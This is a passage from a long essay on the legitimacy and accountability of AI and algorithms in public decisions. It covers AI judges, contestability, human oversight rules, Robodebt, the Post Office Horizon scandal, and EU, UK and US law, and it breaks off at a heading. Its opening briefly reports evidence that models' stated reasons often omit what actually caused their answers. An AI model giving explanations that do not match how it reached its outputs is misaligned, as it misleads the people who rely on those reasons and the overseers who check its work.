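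The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks a machine could give reasons for individual decisions too. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes evaluating an AI judge by its written opinions. Experts would compare them with human judges' opinions without knowing which were which. If the AI's were at least as persuasive as the average human's, Volokh would be willing to let it decide cases. He thinks people should evaluate the result rather than the process behind it, since nobody can observe a human judge's thinking either.

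Volokh is right that a court's opinion is meant to justify its ruling, not to report the judge's thinking. The evidence that models often leave out what caused their answers is therefore less damaging here than it was when engineers wanted to test an output. But people also use opinions to predict how the court will decide the next case. If an AI judge's stated reasons had little to do with how it reached its rulings, someone who relied on those reasons could still lose. Persuasiveness alone is a poor test of either an explanation or an opinion, so courts could also give the system new cases that its earlier reasons ought to settle.

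### Freedom from other people's will

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls having this power domination, whether or not anyone uses it. A state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over it equally. The superhuman system that Rost imagines therefore fails Pettit's non-domination test however benevolent it is, and good results don't overcome the objection, because the kind master produces them too.

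In *Rule by Automation* (2022), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram use the same ideal to defend automation, arguing that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems can make people more free and more equal. A disabled woman whose weekly hours of care depend on a nurse's judgement has reason to stay on good terms with the nurse and to keep quiet about poor treatment. If a published formula gives the same hours to everybody with the same needs, she doesn't have to please anyone. Sparks and Jayaram see this as a fuller version of the rule of law, in which people are subject to rules rather than to one another.

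Bell's account of bureaucracy gives them practical support. Agencies give junior officials discretion partly because simple rules are crude. In 1960, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying once they reached 60, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age, although many older pilots were at much lower risk than many younger ones. Discretion can soften a rule like this, but it also makes decisions inconsistent. A system that weighed many health factors in the same way for everyone could be less crude than the age rule and more consistent than officials using discretion.

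But somebody still chooses the factors. Bell points out that data specialists would select the training data and adjust the system, and that agency leaders might find them harder to manage than the officials they replaced. Engel adds that private companies build all the leading models and keep much of their design secret. The disabled woman would no longer be subject to the nurse's will, but she might be subject to the software company's. Sparks and Jayaram's argument is therefore convincing for a fixed, published formula that only the legislature can change, but much weaker for a model that a contractor updates every few months, because the contractor's staff then have power over every claimant without meeting any of them.

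### A real chance to challenge a decision

Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed. Two hypothetical benefits offices, each deciding 100,000 claims a year, show how it differs from accuracy. In the first, officials get 6% of claims wrong. Of the 6,000 people wronged, 20% appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, so 720 people eventually get the right decision. In the second, an AI system gets 2% wrong, but its letters are so confusing that only 5% of the 2,000 people wronged file an appeal. At the same success rate, 60 people eventually get the right decision.

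The automated office gets much better results, wronging 1,940 people while the other office wrongs 5,280. But a person it has wronged has only a 3% chance of getting the mistake corrected, compared with 12% at the other office. Someone who had to pick an office before applying would sensibly pick the automated one. That is a strong argument for putting results first, but governments seldom face such a stark choice. The automated office could, for example, write clearer letters without losing accuracy.

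Automation can also make decisions easier to challenge. A claimant could ask an agency to rerun its software as if she had one fewer child, whereas an official cannot go back and repeat the original decision with only that fact changed. If the result changed in a way the rules did not allow, she would have good evidence of a mistake. This works only if the agency keeps the version of the system that decided her case and lets her or her representative use it.

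Individual appeals still miss some wrongs. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out that a welfare system could let people challenge every decision and still disadvantage one group in a way that appears only across many cases. The liver score had this problem, because no patient could tell from her own score how it treated people her age.

### Judgement by someone who could be judged

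Sparks and Jayaram allow that people may also want a valuable relationship with those who hold power over them, which would be a reason to keep some human discretion. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson explain what that relationship might be in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They expect the usual argument for human judges, that people catch errors machines miss, to weaken as machines improve. They argue instead that democratic equality means people who make decisions should be liable to have similar decisions made about them. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be the defendant, so the verdict is part of how a community governs itself. On their view, robot judges would not meet this condition unless robots could also be defendants.

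Many human decision-makers are unlikely ever to change places with the people they judge. A well-paid judge could apply for public home care, but she probably never will. A defendant might also prefer a system that is less likely to convict him wrongly over a juror who knows how he feels. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that their requirement concerns the defendant's standing as an equal, whether or not it improves accuracy. That answer is persuasive for a criminal verdict, because the verdict condemns someone on behalf of the community.

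This argument is less persuasive for routine administration. Bell describes how the US Social Security Administration decides disability claims in five fixed steps. At the last step, a grid gives a yes or no for each combination of age, education and physical capacity. An official who reads the answer off the grid could become disabled herself, but the claimant gains little from that, because reading a grid doesn't require the kind of judgement that fellow feeling could inform.

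### Decisions that must stay with people

The non-delegable core is an attempt to define which public decisions people may never hand over to AI. Zeynep Engin and the statistician David Hand introduced it in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), and Engin and colleagues develop it in their 2026 paper. The core covers four kinds of decision, and the table gives a clear case of each, along with a case where automation seems harmless.

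| Kind of decision | Clear case | Case where automation seems harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Determines fundamental rights | Taking a child away from her parents | Adding eligible people to the electoral roll by matching records |
| Uses coercive power | Jailing a defendant before trial | Fining a driver whom a speed camera has caught |
| Has irreversible consequences | Deporting someone to a country where he may be killed | Closing a flood barrier when the tide passes a set height |
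| Needs moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance | Deciding whether a neglected child is safer at home | Accepting a hospital stay as an excuse for a late benefit claim |

A decision belongs to the core if it fits any one of these descriptions. For these decisions, Engin and colleagues require a human to be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", meaning that a person must make the decision, not just supervise from a distance or review outputs afterwards.

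Engin and colleagues argue that only a person or an institution can bear responsibility for a decision, because only they can face sanctions or removal. They also think that authority passes from people to people, for instance from voters to parliament, then to a minister and a civil servant. If the last link in that chain is software, nobody there can answer for the decision. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave open whether AI could make such decisions well, so better software would not weaken their argument.

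They think it would make matters worse. In what they call the accountability-capability paradox, the better a system performs, the harder it is to second-guess and the more pressure officials feel to go along with it. They cite Robodebt, where officials gradually removed human review of the automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a royal commission to establish who was accountable. The case is good evidence that human review can gradually disappear under automation, but Robodebt was a bad system, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a system is excellent.

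Of the three objections Engin and colleagues consider, one is that people already decide when they write the rules that a system follows. They reply that nobody can settle the decisions at issue in advance, so the people who wrote the rules have not decided a case they never foresaw. Another objection is that a second AI could oversee the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain of oversight without putting a person at the end of it.

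Defenders of automated government, including Coglianese and Lehr, argue that a well-designed system can be more consistent than the bureaucracy it replaces, and easier to inspect and challenge. Engin and colleagues consider this the strongest objection to their position. They accept that a system can have these advantages, but reply that such gains improve what it does without changing who answers for it.

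The reply works against the view that consistency is the same as responsibility, because a system could treat every claimant alike and still leave nobody responsible when it treats them all badly. But the reply does not show that a person has to make each decision. Ministers have long answered for thousands of decisions by clerks they have never met, which Engin and colleagues describe as the traditional form of accountability. A minister could answer in the same way for an automated system, such as one that issues speeding fines, if the law made her responsible for it and gave her the power to stop it.

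Engin and colleagues also treat contestability here only as a gain in ability, although elsewhere in the paper they list it among the conditions of legitimacy. A system that is easier to challenge than an official does better on one of their own tests, provided the challenge reaches a person with the power to change the decision. Insisting on an official would also mean 4,000 more wrong decisions a year in the invented benefits offices. Engin and colleagues acknowledge that a state can fail its people by declining to use a system that would serve them better.

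Their case is much stronger for two of the four kinds of decision. If nobody can specify the right moral judgement in advance, their reply to the first objection applies, and a minister who approves the software hasn't really decided the case. If the consequences are irreversible, an appeal comes too late to help the person deported or the child taken into care. A person should generally make both kinds of decision unless waiting for a person would cause the harm at stake, as it might with a flood barrier. When a coercive or rights-affecting decision follows clear rules and can be undone on appeal, it seems enough for a named official to answer for the system and a person to hear the appeal.

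Engin and colleagues also extend the core to patterns that no single decision reveals. Removing one post from a social network seldom threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of removals can narrow what the public can discuss. For these patterns, they ask for an institution that monitors the whole pattern and can correct it, rather than a person behind every removal. This requirement is more practical than their stricter rule, and it would suit many of the routine decisions that rule covers.

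### Could the public write the principles?

A named official may answer for a system and still have no say in the values it applies, because a private company has already trained those values into the model. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) is about this gap in input legitimacy. Abiri starts from constitutional AI, a method the developer Anthropic uses to train its models. The company writes a list of principles, and during training an AI compares the model's answers with the list and rewards those that fit best.

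Abiri identifies two problems, which he calls the opacity deficit and the political community deficit. Publishing the principles helps with the first, because people can at least read and criticise the general rules, although they may still be unable to tell how the model reached a particular decision. It does nothing for the second. A model takes no part in the discussions through which a community works out its values, and a company that writes the principles itself is asking the public to trust it with political choices.

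Abiri proposes that citizens write the principles through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would then have to train every frontier model operating in the citizens' country on these principles, whether a government or a company ran it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a small version of the drafting stage. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. But the participants could not require Anthropic to use the principles in its products.

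Abiri presents his proposal as a thought experiment, partly because it assumes that the training works as its developers claim. An experiment by Engel and his colleagues gives some reason for caution. They gave four language models versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. The models differed in how readily they made the sacrifice, and the researchers then told them which moral approach to follow. Google's Gemini largely complied, Mistral's model did so to some extent, Meta's Llama hardly changed, and Anthropic's Claude resisted utilitarian reasoning. The researchers instructed the models but did not retrain them, so the result supports Abiri's view that public principles have to enter at the training stage. It also means that a government can't assume a model it has bought will adopt the public's values when told to.

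General principles would also leave a lot undecided. Nearly everyone in the valley could agree that the planning system should "protect life and respect farmers' livelihoods" without agreeing on how much flood risk would justify losing a harvest. A legislature can set that figure in an ordinary statute, as it already does for benefit rates. Abiri's proposal is more useful for the many small judgements that no statute covers, such as how a benefits assistant should treat someone who is confused or angry. It would give the public some say in these judgements, but people who lost the vote would still need a way to object when the principles were applied to them.

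### What do people accept?

Studies of perceived legitimacy suggest that people care about more than results. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 5,000 respondents, representative of the US population, read about a qualified job applicant whom an employer rejected and an eligible worker whom a state wrongly refused unemployment benefits. The experiment randomly varied whether an algorithm or people had made each decision. Respondents judged the algorithm more harshly for the same outcome. They were more likely to think it made errors and lacked transparency, but not consistently more likely to think it biased. They were also slightly more willing to take legal action against its decisions, which counts against the fear that people won't contest a machine's decision. Because the applicant was turned down in both stories,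 the experiment doesn't show how people judge an algorithm that gets things right.

The way an agency presents a decision can also change how fair it seems. Engel cites a 2026 article by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach, *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, on how giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. He reports that whether people obey the law depends above all on how they feel officials and courts have treated them or those close to them.

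Some of the wish for a say may be a wish for better results. In an experiment by Engel and two colleagues, participants earned money through a tedious task and paid 30% of it in tax, which was given to organisations from a list of ten. They could give up some of their earnings for more influence over which organisations received the money. The more influence a scheme offered, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most of them expected, correctly, to like the organisations other people chose. Engel concludes that they valued participation largely as a way to send the money where they wanted. The participants were mostly students dividing up donations, so they may have cared less about having a say than people do when their home care or liberty is at stake.

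Reading a few expert comments can also shift attitudes to automated government. In 2023 researchers hired American workers online and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had decided whether they got the better-paid of two tasks. Each worker then read eight expert comments, which were mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Several days later, 1,502 of them answered what looked like an unrelated survey. Their experience with the algorithm had no detectable effect on whether they wanted governments to use such systems, but the comments did. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read about its risks were 8 points less likely. Across all the policies, the favourable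 comments moved opinion by only about 0.04 points on a standardised scale, and they made little difference to views on parole.

If acceptance were enough to justify a system, eight well-chosen comments like those the workers read could make it more legitimate without changing its software, correcting an error, or giving anyone a right of appeal. Engel expects governments to use AI to win public support, including by tailoring messages to individuals, so high approval might show only that the messages worked. Low approval isn't decisive either, since people may wrongly believe a system is inaccurate.

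Acceptance still matters, because a system that people refuse to cooperate with will not produce good results for long. It can also be a sign that people have heard the reasons for the system and find them sound. But a survey combines everyone's opinions, and the people a decision harms may be a small minority. If 90% of the valley's residents approved of the planning system, most of them would be townspeople whose homes it had protected, and the farmer would still not know why his harvest was the one sacrificed.

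## Who answers for the decision, and what does the law demand?

The farmer can ask the river authority why he lost his water. If the engineer who opened the gates tells him that the system recommended it and that she doesn't know why, she has been honest, but he still doesn't know the reason. He could complain to an ombudsman, go to court or write to his member of parliament, but each of them would first have to find somebody with a duty to answer.

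### Explaining, being questioned and facing consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Bovens (2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to check whether an official is accountable, whereas people use the word for almost anything they like about good government. Under his definition, an actor, such as an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

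The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can act on her report. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the official is just providing information. Publishing a system's code is therefore not enough if nobody has the job of reading it and asking questions. Consulting the farmers before the release would not count either, because accountability concerns what someone has already done.

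The engineer at the reservoir cannot explain why releasing a third of the water was right, and the company that built the system may not know either. A court then has little basis for judging the release. Punishing her would be arbitrary, but if the court doesn't punish her, nobody has answered for the farmer's loss.

She can still explain what she knew about the system's record, which gauges she checked and why she stopped checking when she did. A court can question her about this conduct and decide whether it was good enough. An official who follows an output she can't explain is therefore still accountable for relying on it, provided somebody told her beforehand what she had to check.

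A forum often doesn't even know that a system exists. Mark and Morison (2025) write in *Governing AI Decision‐Making* that the public registry included only 5% of the AI systems that Dutch public bodies had reported. A French social security agency at first refused to release the code it used to score welfare claimants, arguing that releasing it would help fraudsters.

### When nobody had enough control

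In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) argues that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who deserves the blame for what it does. People are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control. These conditions are easy to apply to an ordinary machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

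A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The building's manager did nothing wrong. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either of them, but that society cannot do without such machines.

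His argument works best for blame. The manufacturer couldn't predict this particular delay, but it could predict that the lift would sometimes strand people, and somebody chose to install it anyway. Matthias replies, correctly, that a statistic about lifts in general is no guarantee against a particular error. But a person who knowingly accepts a 2% error rate on behalf of 100,000 claimants can fairly be asked to justify it. The law can also require people to pay for harm that was not their fault, as many countries do with the keepers of dangerous animals, and ministers already answer for mistakes by clerks they have never met.

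Matthias's argument about supervision is harder to answer. He says a person cannot supervise a machine that has more information than she does or works too fast for her to follow. Governments want AI systems largely for these advantages. Making an engineer the official supervisor of the planning system doesn't give her the information she lacks.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

Such a supervisor may be blamed for a failure she could not prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect an automated system much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, so that the system and the people behind it keep their reputations.

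Her example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps that would have cooled the core. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that human error was mainly to blame.

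Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But the designers had given them a misleading control room, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that set off the accident. An engineer who empties the reservoir because a gauge is stuck at "full" would be in much the same position.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only one convicted. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety practices.

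Some critics of government algorithms worry that officials will avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this with surveys of the US public in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024). Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge followed an algorithm's advice, in others he rejected its advice to imprison the man, and in others he decided without an algorithm.

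Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. In the first experiment, with 2,765 respondents, people blamed him about 9% more when he followed it than when he decided alone, and about 6% more when he rejected it. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on him. Ozer and colleagues warn that these differences are small, and a later experiment found no significant difference. Kentucky's bail judges seem to have become more lenient because they expected a recommendation to protect them from blame. If these surveys are right, it may protect them less than they think, at least with the public. The surveys don't measure how an official's superiors would react. The judge in the story also had full control of his decision, unlike Elish's operators.

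### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how accountability can fail even when an automated system is simple and the law is clear. Jones's *Fearful and forceless* reports that the scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or about A$4,000 each.

The scheme compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Australian law based most of these benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only a total for a longer period. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

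A simplified example shows what went wrong. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives A$600 a fortnight in benefit for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. She earns nothing while on benefit, so she is entitled to all of it. But averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would have cut her benefit to A$150. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

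Before the scheme, an officer who found a mismatch normally investigated it and could ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of this work. The department wrote to ask the person to explain the difference, sometimes years after she had left the job. If she didn't reply or couldn't find her payslips, the system could use the average and issue a debt without an officer examining her case. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017.

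Several forums could have stopped the scheme early. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal overrode the department's decisions in individual cases, ruling that an average income did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so the rulings attracted little notice and it went on averaging other people's incomes.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Two years earlier, Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had misled officials who were preparing a submission to cabinet about the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) made both findings, which the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney summarises in her statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The forums depended on officials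 to answer their questions.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it could not base a debt on averaging alone. In July 2023 a royal commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* (2024) reports. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC said it could neither impose a sanction nor give the victims a remedy, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It reversed its decision in 2025, after its inspector criticised its commissioner for staying involved despite a conflict of interest.

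In March 2026 the NACC found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. It did not refer the two for criminal charges. It cleared Scott Morrison, who initiated the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed his failure to spot misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

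In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. Their agencies could fine, reprimand or demote those who still worked there, but not those who had left. The government paid far more than any official did. It refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2020 settlement and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

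All three stages Bovens describes eventually took place. But the last finding came nearly 11 years after the scheme began, and for most of the people responsible the main consequence was bad publicity. Elish's crumple zone does not fit this case well, because the scheme had removed the officer who might have taken the blame. The people who received the debts had to prove the system wrong.

### How Horizon's outputs became proof

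In Britain's Post Office scandal, the people who used the accounting software took the blame in court. Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed and run local post offices, had to keep their accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon software from 1999. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

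The law made these prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone using a computer record as evidence in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought the rule burdensome and of little benefit, and Parliament abolished it with effect from 2000. The courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

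This presumption left defendants to find evidence of a fault, though it did not formally require them to prove their innocence. The Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all the evidence of faults. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, said at her trial in 2010 that Horizon could be causing her shortfall, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for its records. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

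The presumption was also a poor guide to whether a shortfall was real. Suppose an accounting system serves 12,000 branches and invents a large shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly accounts. It would produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft also caused about 14 large shortfalls a year, a subpostmaster with a large shortfall would be as likely to be innocent as guilty, even though the system got 99.99% of accounts right. Courts see the accounts with shortfalls, not a random sample, so the system's overall accuracy is weak evidence in those cases.

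In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that its original version was not remotely robust. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by insisting that Horizon was reliable and failing to disclose evidence that it wasn't. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

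The presumption survived these rulings. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change it, and it was still in force when the call closed that April. Restoring the 1984 rule would be simple, but prosecutors might then have to certify every routine device whose readings nobody disputes. A narrower reform could require prosecutors to disclose a system's known errors and show that somebody had tested it for the purpose it served in the case.

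### What carries over to more capable systems

Neither Robodebt nor Horizon was highly capable. Robodebt relied on division, and Horizon added up stamps and pension payments. These cases therefore provide little evidence about a system that outperforms experts, and they don't show that its surprising outputs are usually wrong. People who doubted Robodebt and Horizon could have shown the systems' mistakes with payslips or a full set of transaction records. If an advanced system estimates how many hours of care someone needs, there may be no document that shows whether the estimate is right.

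The institutions' behaviour is more likely to carry over. Both gained money from the software's outputs and controlled much of the evidence against them, so they had the motive and the means to defend the software. They also made the person with the least information show that there had been a mistake. A better system would wrong fewer people, but those people might find it harder to convince judges, who would have better grounds for trusting the system.

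### Do oversight rules protect the wrong people?

Governments often respond to these risks by requiring a person to review an algorithm's output. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that do this. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

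He argues that people usually cannot do the job these policies give them. Most studies of how officials override algorithms support this claim, though the Allegheny screeners are a notable exception. He also argues that the policies make poor systems look safe enough to use. An agency can blame the reviewer for failures while still praising the software for successes.

Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had done poor work, but the chief and the companies had given them an unreliable system.

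Later evidence suggests that reviewers can also get worse with practice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on assistants that give direct answers. People relied on these assistants more over time, which made them less able to detect even obvious mistakes later. An agency that measures only how many files its reviewers clear in a day could mistake this for success.

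In place of relying on reviewers, Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the system violates no fundamental right and suits the decision in question. How much it should do would then depend on how reliable it is and how far the decision calls for judgement about an individual:

| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
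|---|---|---|
| **Reliable system** | Mainly or only the system | Mainly or only people, with the system used where research shows it helps |
| **Unreliable system** | Mainly or only people, with the system used where research shows it helps | People alone |

If people and the system are to work together, the agency would have to test them together, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would use the system. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

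This would repair part of the chain that Bovens describes. The head of the agency would have signed a document stating why the system was fit for use, and a council could question her about it later. She also has the power to change the system, unlike the reviewer who reads its outputs. But almost all the evidence the proposal requires is about the system. While an agency collects that evidence, its officials go on making decisions without anyone having to show that they make them well. If the system would make fewer mistakes than they do, as in the invented benefits offices, the delay harms people.

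### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can still automate such decisions if a law authorises it and protects the people affected. According to guidance from European regulators, an agency can't avoid Article 22 by adding an official who approves everything, because a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement.

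In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a risk score could count as a decision when an official nearly always follows it, even though the official signs the letter. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

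The EU AI Act describes in more detail what a human overseer should be able to do. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, remain alert to automation bias and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. High-risk systems include many that assess claims for public benefits or help judges apply the law. They also include safety components used in supplying water, so the Act might cover an AI system used to manage a reservoir. Article 26 requires the body using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

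None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Mark and Morison find a wider shift towards softer regulation since 2024, in the United States and China as well as the EU.

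### British law

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions but adds safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, people have had a right to be told about a significant automated decision made using their personal data, to respond to it, to have a person intervene and to contest the result.

Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these rights don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if the system strongly influenced the result. An agency that adds a diligent reviewer may therefore reduce a claimant's rights under Article 22C. She can still appeal or go to court under other laws, but the article would not entitle her to any information about the system. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling, but they don't have to follow it because it came after Brexit.

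Huq thinks an older duty can fill part of this gap. In 1976 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, but a newly elected council decided to keep them. The education secretary ordered the new council to carry out the old plan because he thought it had too little time to select the pupils, especially since teachers were threatening not to cooperate.

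The minister lost. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to find the information he needs to answer it. The question here was whether the council was acting unreasonably, and the minister had not found out whether it could run a fair selection without the teachers' help.

Huq argues that when an official relies heavily on an AI system, this duty should extend to finding out whether the system is suitable for the decision and how reliable it is. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns that authorities may face legal trouble if they can't explain where important inputs came from or how good those inputs are.

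The duty is fairly weak, however. Courts let public bodies decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq replies that courts can keep the standard, because an authority may be acting irrationally if it relies on a system while knowing nothing about its reliability. This is an argument about how courts should apply the duty, which a judge could still reject. Courts may already be asking for more when liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent ruling that suggests the home secretary has a heavier duty to inquire before making some decisions to detain migrants.

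### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk scores came from Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected to a drive-by shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the developer kept its method secret and he couldn't properly challenge the scores.

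The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and they must receive a written warning about the tool's weaknesses.

Green thinks this reasoning contradicts itself. The court praised risk tools for improving sentences, but it approved this one's use partly because Loomis would have received the same sentence without it. If a score can never change a sentence, there is no point in showing it to the judge. Green is right about a score that would have to justify a sentence on its own. But a score might prompt a judge to reread the file and find a reason she had missed, and the ruling seems to allow that.

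### What the law says about a surprising output

Most of these rules give an official power or duties without specifying when she should believe the system. The data-protection rules don't help the farmer, because the authority didn't use his personal data to decide on the release. A benefits claimant who receives a bizarre refusal may get a person to review it, but Article 22C gives that person no way to tell whether the system made an error or detected something in the claim.

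Article 14 will give overseers the power to reject a surprising output, but it sets no standard for the evidence they need. It includes a warning about trusting a system too much but none about trusting it too little. An overseer who rejected every output that looked strange to her could claim to be using her powers as intended, even if many of those outputs were right.

*Loomis* comes closer to an answer. A judge may not impose a harsh sentence if her only reason is an unexpectedly high score. In the reservoir example, 8 of the 20 outputs that looked absurd were right, and a similar rule would stop the engineers from acting on any of those 8 unless they found independent support. That is a serious drawback when a dam's safety is at stake. The rule is easier to defend in a criminal court, where the state should not imprison someone for longer because of a score that nobody can explain.

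The Tameside duty is the most useful of these rules because it applies whether an official follows a system or overrides it. The minister in that case overrode a council's decision, and he lost because he hadn't done enough to find out whether the decision was unreasonable. The comparison is imperfect, since the council was elected and had a legal right to run its schools, and no one owes a planning system that kind of respect. But the townspeople would have good reason to complain if the engineers kept the gates shut without checking the dam, and so would the farmer if the engineers opened them because of the 98% record alone.

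If the valley were in England, a court would consider how much the engineers could find out before the season started, and whether they had tried to learn the things that mattered most. It might ask whether they had inspected the gauges and checked how earlier strange recommendations had turned out. If they had done enough to inform themselves, the court could uphold either decision.

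## When is a human override legitimate?

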